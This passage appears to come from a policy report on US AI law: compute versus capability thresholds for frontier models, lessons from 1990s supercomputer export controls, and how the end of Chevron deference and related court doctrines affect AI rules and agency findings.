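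Maldonado prefers a definition based on capabilities, which Congress would direct CAISI to write and update. This would track the danger more closely. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, developers have a reason not to look for one. Capability evaluations also have weaknesses that make them a shaky basis for deciding whether a law applies. Company size seems to be a better test for that purpose, perhaps with a compute threshold to catch small developers with a lot of compute. California's law already partly takes this approach.

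Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies should have to do. Somebody would still have to judge whether their safeguards work.

### The export limits on fast computers

The United States has tried a threshold based on computing power before. In the 1990s officials feared that China, Russia and other countries would use fast American computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so they required export licenses for machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). In January 1996 the government raised it to 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and to 2,000 for military buyers there. Only weeks earlier, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded that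 MTOPS was becoming a poor measure.

Congress nevertheless wrote MTOPS into the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries had to notify the Commerce Department first. If a designated department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the notification level, but had to send Congress a report justifying the change and then wait 180 days.

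Computers improved faster than the limits could be changed. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that single processors introduced that year by Motorola and AMD already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a rule written for supercomputers now covered machines with one chip. In July 1999 President Clinton immediately raised the license limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 MTOPS, but the notification level could not rise to 6,500 until January 2000.

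Clinton proposed another increase in February 2000, but it had not taken effect by July. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Harry Reid complained that a 180-day wait made no sense for products with a three-month innovation cycle, when the government could take tanks and warships off its list of controlled weapons after only 30 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October.

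By then the unit was a bigger problem than the number. MTOPS measured the speed of one machine, but engineers had learned to link many ordinary machines into clusters. In August 2000 the president raised the license limit to 28,000 MTOPS. That December, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid. The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later, nearly a thousand times its 1993 level. According to *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin, 2001), the executive branch kept using MTOPS because the law required it for notifications. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions, and export officials didn't replace the unit until 2006.

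Congress's notification rule did catch some exports, and the executive branch did not always judge the technology well. Westin counted 3,764 completed notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. The Commerce Department responded to 204 of them by asking for a license application, and 165 of those applications never led to a license. The executive branch justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that ten companies would soon sell machines that fast, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one did. An industry coalition had asked for the increase, and officials had relied largely on what the industry told them.

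The closest parallel to AI is clustering, the linking of several computers to work together. A limit on the speed of each computer failed once people could link slower ones. A limit on the training of each model may fail in the same way if groups of smaller models can do what one large model does.

### Technical advice inside the legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own technical adviser, overseen by a board of senators and representatives with equal numbers from each party. The office's staff studied subjects that committees chose and set out the options, usually without recommending one. A new majority in Congress stopped funding it in 1995, two years before Congress wrote the 2,000 MTOPS level into law. GAO took over some of this work when it began producing technology assessments in 2002, and it set up a science and technology team in 2019.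 The Congressional Research Service, which employed McLoughlin and Fergusson, also writes background reports for members.

The loss was plain in the debate of July 2000, when Senator Fred Thompson asked why Congress would want to "fly blindly on something that is so technical and important". He wanted GAO to spend 50 of the 60 days studying each proposed change, which would leave Congress ten days to act on the findings. Congress did require GAO to assess the changes. GAO's reports and testimony from 1999 to 2002 repeatedly found that the president's justifications did not meet the law's requirements. The departments largely disregarded its recommendations, and the limit kept rising.

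Better advice would therefore not have been enough. Competent analysts told Congress that the measure was broken, and Congress left it in place for five more years. Advice probably helps most while legislators are still drafting. The legislators who wrote SB 53 cite a report by a California working group of AI experts, and the report may have improved the law. To keep a threshold accurate, legislators would need that kind of help continually and quickly. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, it grows about fourteenfold during an 18-month assessment.

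### Three ways to keep a line current

Legislators can require a regular review, as California did. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, although many experts still recommend them and they often work well in other countries. The computer limits show one reason for the poor American record. The 1997 act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required the president to assess foreign availability, all significant military uses and the effect on national security before raising the level. But the waiting period started when the president submitted a report, even if the report was poor.

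The weakness of California's review is that nobody has to act on it. Acting on it would also take time, since SB 53 took effect almost a year after legislators introduced it. If they received a recommendation in January 2027 and acted on the same schedule, it would bind developers in January 2028.

A sunset clause is harder to ignore, because the law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the computer controls, had one. It lapsed in August 1994, and President Clinton kept its controls going by executive order. In July 2000 Reid was still complaining that a few senators had blocked a new version, and McLoughlin and Fergusson listed its revision as unfinished in January 2006. The deadline mostly moved power to the president and did not make Congress rewrite the law. A state AI law would probably have no such fallback, so opponents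 of regulation could end it by blocking a single vote. If legislators want a sunset clause, it would be safer to let only the threshold expire and to name an agency that sets the next one if they fail to agree.

That amounts to delegated updating, the fastest of the three. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips used for advanced AI, and the chip maker Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just under the limits. On October 17, 2023, the department announced a new rule covering the redesigned chips. The rule took effect in less than a week because the department skipped the usual 30-day wait, but a year had still passed between the two rules. An agency can also trust the companies it regulates too readily, as the 190,000 MTOPS decision showed.

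Constitutional law limits how much American legislators may delegate, but within those limits the wording of the grant matters a great deal. The 1997 act let the president change the number of MTOPS but not the use of MTOPS, so officials spent years adjusting a measure that experts had told them was invalid. A legislature would repeat that mistake if it let an agency change the 10^26 threshold but not the use of operations as the measure.

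## What did the end of Chevron deference change for AI rules in the United States?

Even if Congress lets an agency update a legal definition, a developer can challenge the new version in court. It could argue, for example, that the Commerce Department's definition of a frontier model is broader than Congress intended. Until June 2024, under Chevron deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

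The change affects only federal agencies and federal statutes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws, and state courts have their own rules about how much to defer to state agencies.

### How Chevron worked: the small electric motors

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution, which set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question in dispute. If it had, that answer was final. If the statute did not address the question or was ambiguous, the court asked only whether the agency's answer was reasonable. Judges had to accept a reasonable answer even if they would have chosen a different one.

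*National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, shows both steps. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for certain "small electric motors". The department issued them in 2010 for motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower, and estimated that they would eliminate the need for about eight new power plants. The manufacturers' trade association, NEMA, sued, arguing that a small motor could have no more than one horsepower, and in some designs no more than half. If NEMA was right, the whole rule would be invalid, because the department had included the bigger motors when it calculated the benefits.

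The statute defined a small electric motor in two parts, separated by a comma. It had to be a "NEMA general purpose" motor of a certain type, and it had to be "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" a 1987 NEMA publication. Frame numbers measure a motor's physical size, not its power. But the publication also contained tables of ratings, and no small motor in those tables had more than one horsepower. The judges had to decide whether Congress had adopted the tables or only the frame sizes.

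Two of the three judges found that Congress had not clearly adopted the tables. A phrase normally modifies the words closest to it, so the reference to the publication seemed to modify the frame sizes. Congress also knew how to limit horsepower, since the same act set a range of 1 to 200 for another class of motors. At the second step, the department had a good practical argument. The manufacturers advertised motors of up to three horsepower, built in these small frames, as general purpose in their own catalogs. The majority upheld the rule but added that the department's reading was not necessarily the only permissible one.

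Judge Dennis Shedd dissented. He thought the definition was clear and meant the opposite. In his view, the 1987 publication governed the whole definition, a House committee report had referred to motors "of less than one horsepower", and the department had changed its account of the definition once it was in court. Under Chevron, the outcome depended on whether the text was ambiguous, and the judges couldn't agree on that.

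### Why the Supreme Court ended it

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when fishing companies objected to paying for government observers on their boats. Six justices voted to overrule Chevron, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts.

Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies. The act requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It also requires judges to review an agency's policy choices and findings of fact deferentially, but it has no such requirement for questions of law. Roberts concluded that Congress wanted judges to answer those independently.

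Chevron's defenders argued that Congress leaves gaps in a statute because it wants the agency to fill them. Roberts called this a fiction, since legislators may leave a gap because they never noticed the problem or couldn't resolve it. He added that judges routinely look for the best reading of unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency. He saw no reason to accept a merely reasonable reading when an agency is involved, writing that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

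Roberts granted that agencies know their subjects but denied that this makes them better at interpreting ambiguous laws. In a technical case, the parties and the agency can explain the technology to the judge. The motors case gives him some support, because the judges argued mainly about a comma and a cross-reference, and hardly at all about how motors work. Roberts also complained that after forty years nobody could say how unclear a statute had to be before courts should defer to the agency.

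The majority left the results of earlier Chevron cases in place, so its ruling did not undo the motors rule.

### The motors case decided again

If the same lawsuit were first filed today, the judges would ask only which reading is best. The comma and the horsepower range elsewhere in the act would still help the department, because they are evidence of what Congress meant. The catalogs would help much less, because they show only that the department's reading made sense in the market of 2010. The Supreme Court holds that a statute keeps the meaning it had when enacted, which was 1992 for this act. The department's changing explanations would also count against it more.

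It is hard to say who would win. The two judges in the majority thought the text strongly supported the department, so they might well vote the same way. But a judge who found the question close and leaned slightly toward NEMA would have upheld the rule under Chevron, and would now have to strike it down. In *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, a post published by the Institute for Law & AI shortly before the ruling, Bullock (2024) expected lawsuits like NEMA's to succeed more often.

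The ruling also makes it harder for an agency to change how it interprets a statute. Later editions of NEMA's publication counted enclosed motors as general purpose, which the 1987 edition did not. The Fourth Circuit left open whether the department could regulate enclosed motors so that the department would keep some flexibility. Today, once a court has settled the meaning of a term, an agency can't adopt a different meaning unless Congress has given it that choice.

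Businesses may welcome this stability. In the Supreme Court's *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), a companion case to Loper Bright, Justice Neil Gorsuch described how successive administrations had reversed each other's reading of broadband law. Roman Martinez, the fishing companies' lawyer, complained that people had to keep checking the regulations to see whether the law had changed, even though Congress had done nothing. AI developers would gain the same stability. But if a judge decided in 2027 what "frontier model" means, and training methods then changed, regulators might have to wait for Congress to amend the statute.

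### Justice Kagan's reply

Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, argued that many statutes have no single best meaning for a judge to find. One example is whether a chain of amino acids must have a specific, defined sequence to count as a "protein", which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Another statute protects "distinct" populations of animals. Washington State's western gray squirrels live apart from others of their species but are genetically similar to them, and a judge can't use a dictionary to decide whether that makes them distinct. The wildlife agency has biologists and has dealt with the same question for other species. It also answers to a president whom voters can replace. Kagan therefore thought that Congress would usually want the agency to choose, and she pointed out that Congress could have abolished Chevron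 at any time in forty years but had not.

At oral argument in January 2024, Bullock reports, Justice Kagan worried about the government's ability to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI. Her dissent lists questions on which she expected judges to play a commanding role from then on, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

How far this is true depends on the kind of question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested at oral argument that the definition of a "drug" might be a question of law, but that whether a particular cholesterol-reducing product is a drug might depend on how it works in the body. Martinez agreed that the second question looked more like one of fact, or of applying law to fact. In the same way, judges would decide whether a statutory ban on models that conduct "cyberattacks" covers the silent copying of data. Evaluators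 test whether a given model can do this, and Loper Bright did not change the deference that judges give to factual findings.

Kagan's argument is strongest where the meaning of a word can't be separated from a measurement. Suppose a law covers models that give "expert-level" help with hacking, and a model solves most of the easy challenges in a test but only some of the harder ones. A judge would need to know what human experts can do before deciding what the phrase requires. The majority acknowledged that judges had deferred on such mixed questions in older cases, such as in 1944, when the Supreme Court accepted a labor board's finding that newsboys were "employees". But Roberts added that the Court had been inconsistent about this, so an AI agency could not count on deference.

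### What an agency can still rely on

An agency's reading can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, another 1944 case, the reading's weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. Roberts wrote that a reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If CAISI published experiments showing that small distilled models could match large ones at hacking, and Commerce cited them when it explained its definition, a judge would have good reason to give that definition weight, but would still rule against the department if he or she disagreed with it.

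Congress can do better by expressly giving the choice to the agency. The majority cited a labor statute that exempts some companions of elderly people, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". It also cited a nuclear statute that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. An AI law could use similar wording. Vaguer words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also give an agency room to choose.

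When a statute grants this kind of discretion, the judge determines its limits and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. In Martinez's example, if Congress lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses the color, but a court decides whether pink counts as red.

### Two ways to write the same law

Imagine that Congress passes a one-sentence licensing law:

> No person may release a frontier model without a license from the Secretary of Commerce.

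Or imagine that it adds a definition:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model that the Secretary designates by regulation as among the most capable, considering training computation, the results of capability evaluations and the risk of serious harm to the public. The Secretary may change these measures and must review them every year.

Commerce then issues a rule covering a distilled model. Its developer used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train it, but it is as good at hacking as the largest models. The developer sues.

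Under the one-sentence law, the judge would have to decide what "frontier model" meant when Congress passed it. The developer would point out that California and New York had both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, and argue that Congress had very large training runs in mind. Commerce would answer that the industry uses the term for the most capable models, whatever their size. Commerce may have the better argument, but the judge would still have to decide how capable a model must be, and at what, without guidance from the statute. The judge might treat the power to license as including a power to fill in such details, but that would be uncertain until an appeals court ruled. If Commerce lost on the meaning of the term, only Congress could fix the problem.

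With the definition added, the judge would start from Congress's instruction that the Secretary choose. The model is general-purpose, and the Secretary may consider evaluations as well as computation, so the rule is within the authority Congress granted. The developer could still argue that Commerce had ignored contrary test results or failed to explain itself. If the judge agreed, Commerce could usually redo the work and reissue the rule. But if Commerce tried to license a program that only plays chess, it would lose, because a chess program isn't general-purpose, however capable it is.

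Bullock recommends this sort of drafting and gives the example of a grant of discretion to define "frontier model." Bullock also describes an alternative, in which Congress orders courts to defer to a named agency's reasonable reading of named provisions, which would bring back Chevron for one statute. Congress can probably do this because the Loper Bright majority relied on an ordinary act of Congress and not on the Constitution, but Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas consider Chevron-style deference unconstitutional. Giving an agency the power to define a term avoids most of this constitutional dispute, since both sides in Loper Bright accepted that Congress can grant that power.

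The drawback is that the instability Gorsuch complained about would return. A new president could appoint a Secretary who designates far fewer models. The listed criteria would limit this, because the new Secretary would have to explain the change in terms of computation, test results and risk.

### Licensing models under an old statute

If Congress passes neither version, officials might look for the power they need in laws written long before frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase that dates from 1938. Bullock thought Chevron had helped agencies apply such language to new technology, and that they would now lose more of the resulting lawsuits.

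The major questions doctrine is an even bigger obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to push electricity production away from coal under a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act. *Loper Bright* repeats a line from that case, that Congress rarely makes extraordinary grants of power through "modest words" or "vague terms".

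A requirement that every frontier model have a license before release would very probably count as a major question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to authorize it. A smaller demand may be lawful under an old statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the source of the 10^26 threshold, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on their largest training runs. Dean Ball, who co-wrote a proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, thinks the act clearly allows this reporting requirement. Arguing that the act lets the government forbid a release would be much harder.

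The lawsuit over President Trump's tariffs shows how the justices treat a broad emergency statute. The administration had imposed the tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. At the argument in November 2025, Solicitor General D. John Sauer said that the law's whole purpose was to confer major powers, so it would be odd not to find one there (CNN, 2025). Roberts objected that "the statute doesn't use the word tariffs", and Sauer answered that it does refer to regulating importation. The Court ruled against the tariffs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed, but according to the case archive Oyez, Kagan wrote that ordinary methods of interpretation settled the matter without the major questions doctrine. An official who tried to license AI models under an emergency law that mentions neither AI nor licenses could therefore lose the votes of justices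 who reject the doctrine as well as those who apply it.

The doctrine is less of a threat to the two imagined laws, because both use the word "license". It could still matter under the one-sentence version if Commerce decided that "frontier model" covered most business software.

### When Congress gives away too much

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of it Congress can delegate. A statute that delegates power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses it. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for breaking this rule in only one year, 1935, but opponents of regulation keep asking it to do so again.

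In June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission, and Congress had set no maximum. Justice Kagan's opinion for the 6–3 majority in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* upheld the arrangement because Congress had stated the fund's purposes and told the commission to collect an amount "sufficient" for them, which meant it could not collect much more or much less. The majority also allowed a private company to work out the figures because the commission kept the final say, which matters for any plan to have private evaluators test AI models on an agency's behalf.

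The imagined definition would almost certainly pass this test. A law that let the Secretary license any software for any reason would be more vulnerable, particularly if one of the three dissenters' views gained support. Congress needs to be explicit about the power it is granting to satisfy the major questions doctrine, and about the limits of that power to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. A list of criteria helps with both. Congress may have more freedom to delegate power over foreign trade. Thomas argued in his dissent in the tariff case that the nondelegation doctrine doesn't apply there, which would make it easier to defend broad powers over exports of AI chips and models.

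### How often deference decided the case

Law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,300 federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when judges applied Chevron, 56.0% when they applied Skidmore and 38.5% when they gave no deference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Skidmore remains, so agencies might lose about 21 more of every 100 cases that judges would once have decided under Chevron.

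That is probably too many. Barnett and Walker warned that judges may have chosen the kind of deference that led to the result they already wanted. Such selection can produce a large gap in win rates even if deference has no effect. Suppose agencies bring 60 strong cases and win 90% of them, and bring 40 weak cases and win 30% of them. Judges mention Chevron in 50 of the strong cases and 15 of the weak ones. Agencies would then win 76% of the Chevron cases and 47% of the others, even though no judge changed a vote because of Chevron.

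Other figures also suggest a smaller effect, at least for some agencies and courts. In Barnett and Walker's data, the FTC won more often when judges did not apply Chevron. A 2008 study found that agencies won about 76% of the Supreme Court cases in which the justices applied Chevron, similar to their record in other cases. By 2024 the justices had not deferred under Chevron for eight years, but the lower courts were still using it regularly, so any change should show up there.

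A Bloomberg Law count in early September 2024 found that agencies had won only 4 of the 26 cases decided since the ruling, or 15%. That rate is too low for the loss of deference to explain fully. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 38.5% of cases when courts gave them no deference. At that rate, agencies would win 4 or fewer of 26 cases only about 1% of the time. These early cases were probably unusual, since they came from the first ten weeks and the article's headline attributes the hard line to judges appointed by Republicans.

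Which judge hears a case may matter more now. Kagan cited another study by Barnett and Walker, with Christina Boyd, which found that Chevron had a "powerful constraining effect on partisanship" in judges' decisions. Roberts replied that judges who reach Chevron's second step of course tend to agree, because that step favors the agency. Even so, a developer planning to challenge an AI rule now has more reason to care which court hears the case.

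Win rates also leave out rules that agencies never write. A 2014 study of officials who draft regulations suggested that they interpret statutes less aggressively when they don't expect Chevron to apply. If agencies respond to Loper Bright by writing more cautious rules, their win rate could recover even while they regulate less.

### Bullock's worry and Ball's

Bullock expected the end of Chevron to lead to fewer and less ambitious regulations, and thought it would limit AI rules more than most. The case for deference had always been strongest for technology that changes quickly and that judges find hard to understand. The Fourth Circuit made the same point in the motors case, quoting an earlier ruling that deference is "particularly great" in such areas.

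Ball took a more favorable view in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, written a few days after the ruling. Ball thought the Court was right, because judges should resolve unclear laws, even highly technical ones, and Chevron had let unaccountable agencies keep growing. Ball expected the effects to take years to appear and thought they might be smaller than people feared. But Ball was not confident that judges would do this well, since the Supreme Court had repeatedly avoided clear answers in cases about the internet, and Kagan had once joked that the justices "are not the nine greatest experts" on it.

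Bullock's prediction looks right for old statutes, where an agency has to find its authority in words not written with AI in mind. It is less convincing for a new AI law because Congress, if it can agree on the wording, can restore most of the agency's freedom in a sentence or two.

The ruling also doesn't always favor less regulation. In the original Chevron case, the agency read the Clean Air Act in a way that helped industry, and an environmental group lost. Ball notes that the Federal Communications Commission relied on deference both to impose net neutrality rules and to repeal them. If a future Commerce Department interpreted an AI safety law so narrowly that it covered almost nobody, courts wouldn't defer to that interpretation either, although critics would first have to show they had a right to sue.

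Ball worried most that officials might stop making formal rules. The reports that Biden required already put Commerce staff in regular contact with AI companies by email, outside any formal procedure. An official could use that contact to tell a company that the department disliked a safety practice, or would prefer the company to delay a model until after an election. Only the company could challenge such a request in court, and Ball wasn't sure on what grounds. A company that needs the department's goodwill may comply instead, and then no judge will examine whether the request was lawful.

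## How closely do American courts check an agency's scientific findings?

A developer can sue over an agency's formal decision about its model, and much of the case may depend on evidence rather than the wording of the statute. Since the end of Chevron deference, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but they still defer considerably to its factual findings and predictions. The developer will therefore try to frame its complaint as a question of law, while the agency will try to frame it as a question of science.

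A single word in a law can raise both legal and factual questions. Before approving certain projects, federal agencies must write a "detailed" statement of the projects' environmental effects. In the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges decide what "detailed" means, but that which details a particular statement needs is mostly a question of fact for the agency. An AI law might cover models that can break into "well-defended" networks. A judge would decide whether a network with no security staff can count as well defended, but would probably accept CAISI's explanation of why a model that broke into a simulated network could or couldn't break into a real one.

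### The two tests

The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to set aside findings that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), this test covers most of an agency's policy choices and the facts it finds in ordinary rulemaking. When a statute requires the agency to hold a formal hearing, similar to a trial, "substantial evidence" must instead support its findings, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion.

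Neither test requires the judge to agree with the agency. Suppose a law bars the release of any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The agency's experts put the chance at 15%, and the judge would put it at 8% from the same evidence. The developer would win if the judge were deciding the question afresh, but under either test the agency wins as long as a reasonable official could have reached 15% from that evidence.

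A judge reviews the agency's decision using the record, which is the file of evidence and comments the agency had when it decided. The judge may uphold the decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if its lawyers offer better ones in court.

### Lead in gasoline

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the judges of the D.C. Circuit argued openly about how much science a judge should learn in order to review an agency's findings. Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and in November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. Manufacturers of lead additives sued. Two of the first three judges to hear the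 case threw the rule out because they thought EPA had misjudged the medical data. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

The science was difficult because people took in lead from several sources. Most came from food, and some children in old houses also ate flakes of lead paint. A study of seven cities had found no significant correlation between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. EPA answered that diets differ between cities, and relied instead on comparisons within one metropolitan area, where city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. Another study found that women living 3.7 meters from a highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women living 38 or 122 meters away. In an experiment, prisoners who volunteered breathed air high in lead for 18 weeks, and the lead in their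 blood nearly doubled.

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that no single study had to prove the case, as long as the evidence as a whole gave EPA a rational basis for acting. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Wright admitted that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision. The statute also helped EPA a great deal, because Wright read "endanger" to require a significant risk rather than proof of actual harm. Congress had in effect chosen a low standard of proof.

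Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in dissent, found the same evidence thin and the logic full of gaps. He pointed out that every other government department EPA had asked for comment had criticized its health case.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought judges should stay out of such arguments. He called it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence, because judges with opposing views would each find a plausible but simplistic reason to prefer one study to another. He thought they would do more good by insisting on better procedures, which bring out the facts before the agency decides. He was annoyed that the court had to work out from EPA's file what the agency had done and when, and he wanted agencies to organize their evidence and show when the public had been able to comment on each piece. He still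 accepted that a court could strike down an irrational decision.

Judge Harold Leventhal, also in the majority, took this as advice to give up whenever the science got hard. He summarized his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He replied that judges already learn technical background for patent cases, and that to review an agency they need only enough to tell whether it reasoned sensibly. If Congress lost faith in generalist judges, it could set up specialized courts. Leventhal also thought that courts had let Congress give agencies such broad powers because judges would check how agencies used them. He considered an empty check worse than none, since it would lend a court's approval to a decision that no judge had really examined.

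The five-to-four split over the same studies is the kind of result Bazelon feared. But the highway study had a second part, which the manufacturers thought undermined the first. In another neighborhood, women living 33.5 meters from a highway had no more lead in their blood than women living 457 meters away. A judge who checked only procedure could have confirmed that EPA had answered this point, but not that the answer made sense. The majority had read enough to see that it did. Lead in the air fell by more than 60% within about 30 meters of the road, so both groups lived too far away for much difference to show. This suggests Leventhal was right, at least when lawyers on both sides explain the studies to the judges.

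### What the Supreme Court kept

In 1978, two years after the lead case, the Supreme Court blocked Bazelon's approach. It ruled in *Vermont Yankee*, a case about nuclear power, that courts may not add procedures to those the law requires. According to a D.C. Bar article, Bazelon's approach would have let judges order procedures such as the cross-examination of witnesses. Leventhal had developed milder requirements that agencies disclose the data behind a rule and answer significant comments. Agencies must still answer such comments.

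Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show how strict and how lenient the resulting review can be. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, even though nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. As Caputo explains, the justices thought courts should defer when an agency has to estimate how a technology will progress. Courts should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasting what criminals could do with a new AI model seems to involve this kind of prediction.

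Later that month the Court ruled against an agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. Safety officials had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, mainly because they expected drivers to detach the belts. They had not considered requiring airbags alone. The opinion lists four ways for a decision to be arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
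- It entirely ignored an important part of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
- The decision is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The second is the easiest for a judge to apply without much technical knowledge. A judge can more easily notice that officials did not consider airbags than calculate how many lives airbags would save.

### A missed comment and a misnamed gas

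That kind of review can still be severe. EPA tightened its limits on ozone in 2015, which required states to submit new plans for controlling pollution that drifts into neighboring states. The agency later announced it would reject more than 20 of those plans, and it wrote a single federal plan to replace them. Critics asked during the comment period whether the federal plan's requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices suspended the plan because EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented for the other four. *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule* (Howe, 2024) reports her objection that the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan".

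Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion also confused nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, with nitrogen oxides, which help form smog (Reilly and King 2024, *Post-Chevron era tests courts’ readiness to tackle science*). The Court later corrected the text. The New Republic's *This Is Why the Supreme Court Shouldn’t Try to Do the EPA’s Job* points out that the justices circulate opinions among themselves several times before release, and that neither they nor their clerks seem to have noticed the error. The mistake didn't affect the result, which depended on the unanswered comment. But the pollutant's name was one of the easier technical points in the case, and the Court ended Chevron deference the day after it issued the opinion.

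A year later, in the railway case *Seven County*, the Court was much more forgiving. A federal board had approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of Utah. Its environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because of that gap, and all eight justices who took part voted to reverse the D.C. Circuit's decision. Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about what to analyze, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

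This extra deference may not extend to AI regulation. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the deference depends on the environmental statute in the case, which only requires agencies to prepare a report. A licensing law for AI models would also limit what the agency may decide, so courts would probably apply ordinary *State Farm* review. Kavanaugh noted that an applicant whose project an agency rejects can still argue that the agency weighed environmental harm too heavily. A developer refused a license would be in a similar position.

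In both cases the justices asked whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, yet they were strict in 2024 and lenient in 2025. Caputo thinks the Court defers when deference makes government simpler. Industry also liked the result both times. Bolinder (2026) argues that review under *State Farm* should always be extremely deferential. Until courts adopt that view, an AI agency would be unwise to count on such deference.

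### An imagined CAISI finding

Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce refuse a license to any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. CAISI tests a new model with its safeguards off, and the model gets into a simulated network in 9 of 12 attempts. CAISI finds that the model crosses the threshold, and the Secretary refuses the license.

The developer can challenge the refusal. It might not be able to challenge CAISI's report on its own, because courts review only final agency actions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have declined to review agency publications and press releases. A company could therefore lose customers over a test report that no judge ever examines.

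In court, the developer objects that no security staff were defending the network, that another evaluator's test produced much lower scores, and that the model would have been safe to release with its safeguards on.

CAISI would probably lose if it said nothing about the missing security staff, because it would have ignored an important part of the problem. If it repeated the test with a security team on duty and the model still got in 5 times out of 12, a judge would be unlikely to insist on fifty attempts, though the developer's experts might want them. CAISI could also prefer its own test to the other evaluator's if it explained why, as EPA did when it discounted the comparison between cities. The third objection resembles the one about airbags, so the Secretary would need to show that officials had considered a release with safeguards and explain why they rejected it.

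A record that contained the following would probably survive:

- the exact version of the model, the tools and computation it had, and the results of every attempt, including the failures
- an explanation of how the simulated network relates to the threshold in the statute, and of what the simulation leaves out
- test results that point the other way, with reasons for giving them less weight
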